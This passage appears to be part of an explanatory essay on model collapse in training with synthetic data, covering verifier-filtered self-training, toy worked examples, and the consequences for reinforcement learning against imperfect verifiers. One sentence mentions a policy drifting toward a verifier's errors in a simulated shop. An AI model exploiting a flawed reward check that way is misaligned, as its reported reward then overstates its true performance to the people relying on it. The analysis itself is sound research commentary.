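Their definition of failure is also strict, because it includes a fit that stays close to the truth but doesn't converge to it. Even if no real data arrives after the first batch of 100 numbers, the expected variance never falls below 98% of the true value. Together, these results make a dramatic collapse unlikely if developers keep their real data. The gradual loss of rare cases is a more realistic concern, and Schaeffer and colleagues expect some of it.

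### What a verifier adds

None of these models checks its own output, but most agent training systems do. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies many rounds of rejection sampling, where the model trains each time on the data that a verifier accepted.

Their theory uses linear regression, where a model estimates the coefficients θ that relate an input x to an output y. The verifier has its own opinion θ_c about the coefficients, and accepts a data point if

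|y − xᵀθ_c| ≤ r‖x‖ + σ_c

The right-hand side is the tolerance, and a smaller r makes the verifier stricter. The distance between θ_c and the true coefficients is the verifier's bias.

After one round, the model's average squared error has three parts:

- Sampling noise in the generated data, which shrinks as the number of accepted points grows.
- What remains of the original model's random error. Filtering reduces this part, because it removes points that reflect the model's mistakes.
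- The squared bias that the verifier introduces.

Filtering helps early because a model trained on few real examples has a large random error. A moderately good verifier can reduce that error by more than its own bias adds. Part of the improvement comes from the verifier, because each of its yes-or-no answers adds a little information that isn't in the generated data.

Over many rounds, the model converges to θ_c. A one-dimensional example shows how this can first help and then hurt. Suppose that the true value is 10, the verifier believes it is 10.5, and it accepts any number within 2 of that. The model starts with an estimate of 9, generates a very large number of values with a standard deviation of 1, and takes the average of the accepted ones as its new estimate:

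| Round | Model's estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 9.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 9.51 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 9.79 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 9.97 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 10.10 | 0.10 |
| Limit | 10.50 | 0.50 |

The model is best after three rounds, but someone who doesn't know the true value can't tell when to stop. Near the end, each round closes about 23% of the remaining gap to 10.5. With a stricter verifier that accepted only values within 1 of its belief, each round would close about 71% of the gap, but the model would still approach 10.5.

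Yi and colleagues prove the general version. For some constant ρ below 1, the expected squared distance between the model and θ_c after k rounds is at most

ρ^(2k) × (initial squared distance) + (accumulated sampling noise)

The noise term disappears if the number of accepted points keeps growing. An unbiased verifier therefore leads the model to the truth. A slightly biased one improves the model until the verifier's bias prevents further gains, and a strongly biased one leaves the model worse than it started.

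### Many rounds with and without a check

The researchers tested this on an image model that began with 500 real pictures of handwritten digits. In each of 40 rounds, the model generated new digits, a second network scored how real they looked, and the model trained on the highest-scoring 10% for each digit. Image quality improved quickly and then levelled off. The Fréchet inception distance, which rises when images are poor or lack variety, was 21.2 for the best filtered model and 17.6 for a model trained on 60,000 real pictures. Without the filter, image quality became much worse and the digits lost their variety.

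The best verifier had been trained on those 60,000 pictures, 120 times as many as the generator had started with. Verifiers trained on fewer pictures led to an earlier plateau or a decline. Yi and colleagues attribute part of the plateau to the verifier's tendency to reject the kinds of digits that were harder to generate.

The results were less dramatic in the language test, where a 135-million-parameter model wrote summaries of news articles for 15 rounds and trained on the 12.5% that shared the most words with human-written summaries. Its word-overlap score rose and then stabilised. Without filtering, the score fluctuated around its starting value and didn't collapse. The filter and the final test used the same measure, so the gain shows that the model learned to share more words with human-written summaries, which may be only part of what makes a good summary.

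Even a perfect verifier can be too strict. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, 2026) analyses linear regression with a verifier that knows the true answer and accepts any response within a distance δ of it. Reducing δ makes the accepted answers more accurate but leaves fewer of them. When training updates only some of the model's parameters, the error in the frozen ones also affects which examples pass, and the model's total error can first fall and then rise as δ shrinks.

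Some randomness in the generated answers helps. If the answers vary little, the verifier mostly accepts answers to questions the model already got right, so the model learns little. If they vary more, the model sometimes gives a good answer to a question it usually gets wrong, and the verifier can select that answer. Too much randomness raises the error again. If each round updates all parameters and δ is small compared with the randomness, the original error shrinks by a constant factor every round.

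### A verifier can move the point of collapse

Yi and colleagues' regression theory assumes that the spread of the generated answers is fixed and describes only where their centre ends up. If the model also learns the spread from filtered data, the filtering can eliminate that spread.

In *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) added a verifier to the bell-curve example with accumulating data, which is stable without a filter. The verifier keeps only the samples closest to a preferred point. The mean then moves to that point and the variance goes to zero, even though no data are ever removed from the pool. Each accepted batch is narrower than the distribution it was drawn from, and the original data become an ever smaller share of the pool.

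The variance declines as a power law and after t rounds is at most proportional to t^(−ψ), for some positive ψ. If the mean has already reached the preferred point and the verifier keeps the closest half of the samples, ψ is about 0.86. Going from 10 to 100 rounds then cuts the variance to about a seventh, whereas without the verifier it would barely fall.

On this view, a verifier only changes where a model collapses, from a random place to whatever the verifier favors. I find this convincing for a verifier that ranks answers by how closely they match one ideal, or that covers only part of the range of good answers. Qiao and colleagues have the second case in mind, such as a hospital that checks synthetic records against its own few patients. Their theory suggests that a verifier with representative reference data could avoid the problem.

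A verifier that accepts every correct answer is different because it does not favor one correct solution over another. Suppose a model solves a problem by method A in 60% of attempts and by method B in 20%, and fails in the rest. Training on only the correct attempts gives 75% for A and 25% for B, which removes the failures but keeps the ratio between the methods at three to one. Chance can still eliminate B over many rounds, as it does with rare events in an unfiltered model, and the verifier's verdicts would not bring it back.

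### What carries over to reinforcement learning

The models in this theory are meant to match the real data, so a bell curve that loses its variance has failed. Reinforcement learning aims to maximise a reward, which, as Yi and colleagues note, needn't reproduce the distribution of real data. A policy can therefore improve by narrowing its output, as it does when it stops producing wrong answers. Narrowing becomes harmful when it removes good alternatives, or the unusual attempts that would have solved a harder task later.

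Running code, as in Absolute Zero, brings in outside information at every round, so the argument that self-training must drift without real data doesn't apply directly. But this protects the policy only as far as the check is right. Ding and Wang (2026), in *Grounded Scaling*, give a bound for training against an imperfect verifier. If rewards lie between −C and C, and ε measures how far the outcomes according to the verifier differ from the true ones (as a Kullback-Leibler divergence), then

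true average reward ≥ average reward from the verifier − C√(2ε)

With C = 1 and ε = 0.02, a measured reward of 0.9 guarantees a true reward of at least 0.7. The guarantee weakens if ε grows during training, which can happen when the policy moves towards the verifier's errors, as it did in the simulated shop. The bound applies to any verifier, but Ding and Wang, who work at Alibaba, use it to argue for training in commercial environments where payments and deliveries confirm the outcome.

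Reinforcement learning can also reduce variety among correct answers more directly than filtering does. Take methods A and B again, in a toy policy with one adjustable score per method. The average reward is 0.8, so a correct attempt by either method has an advantage of 0.2 before any division by the standard deviation. The expected update to a method's score is its probability times its advantage:

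- A: 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12
- B: 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04

The more common method is reinforced three times as much, so its lead grows even though both methods are equally good. Under GRPO, the updates stop once every attempt succeeds, which prevents further narrowing on this task but doesn't restore B. In a real language model, the methods share parameters, so the effect may be weaker or stronger than in this example.

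The falling entropy in Absolute Zero and its slightly lower chance of success over many attempts fit this pattern but don't prove that it is the cause. Tool-R0's smaller models could have plateaued early because they lost variety or because small models are limited. The digit and news experiments compare training with and without a check more cleanly, but both trained models to imitate accepted outputs, so neither measures how quickly a policy loses variety when trained with rewards.

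The risk is probably greater for the tasks than for the answers. An interpreter can check whether an exercise runs and what it outputs, but not whether the last thousand exercises were all about sorting lists. Something else has to keep the tasks varied, such as a stored collection of human-written tasks or Tool-R0's random choice of subject areas. GRPO normally discards each batch of rollouts after using it, which is closer to replacing data than accumulating it. If a system also replaces its tasks every round, it keeps no varied data from which a later model could recover the lost variety.
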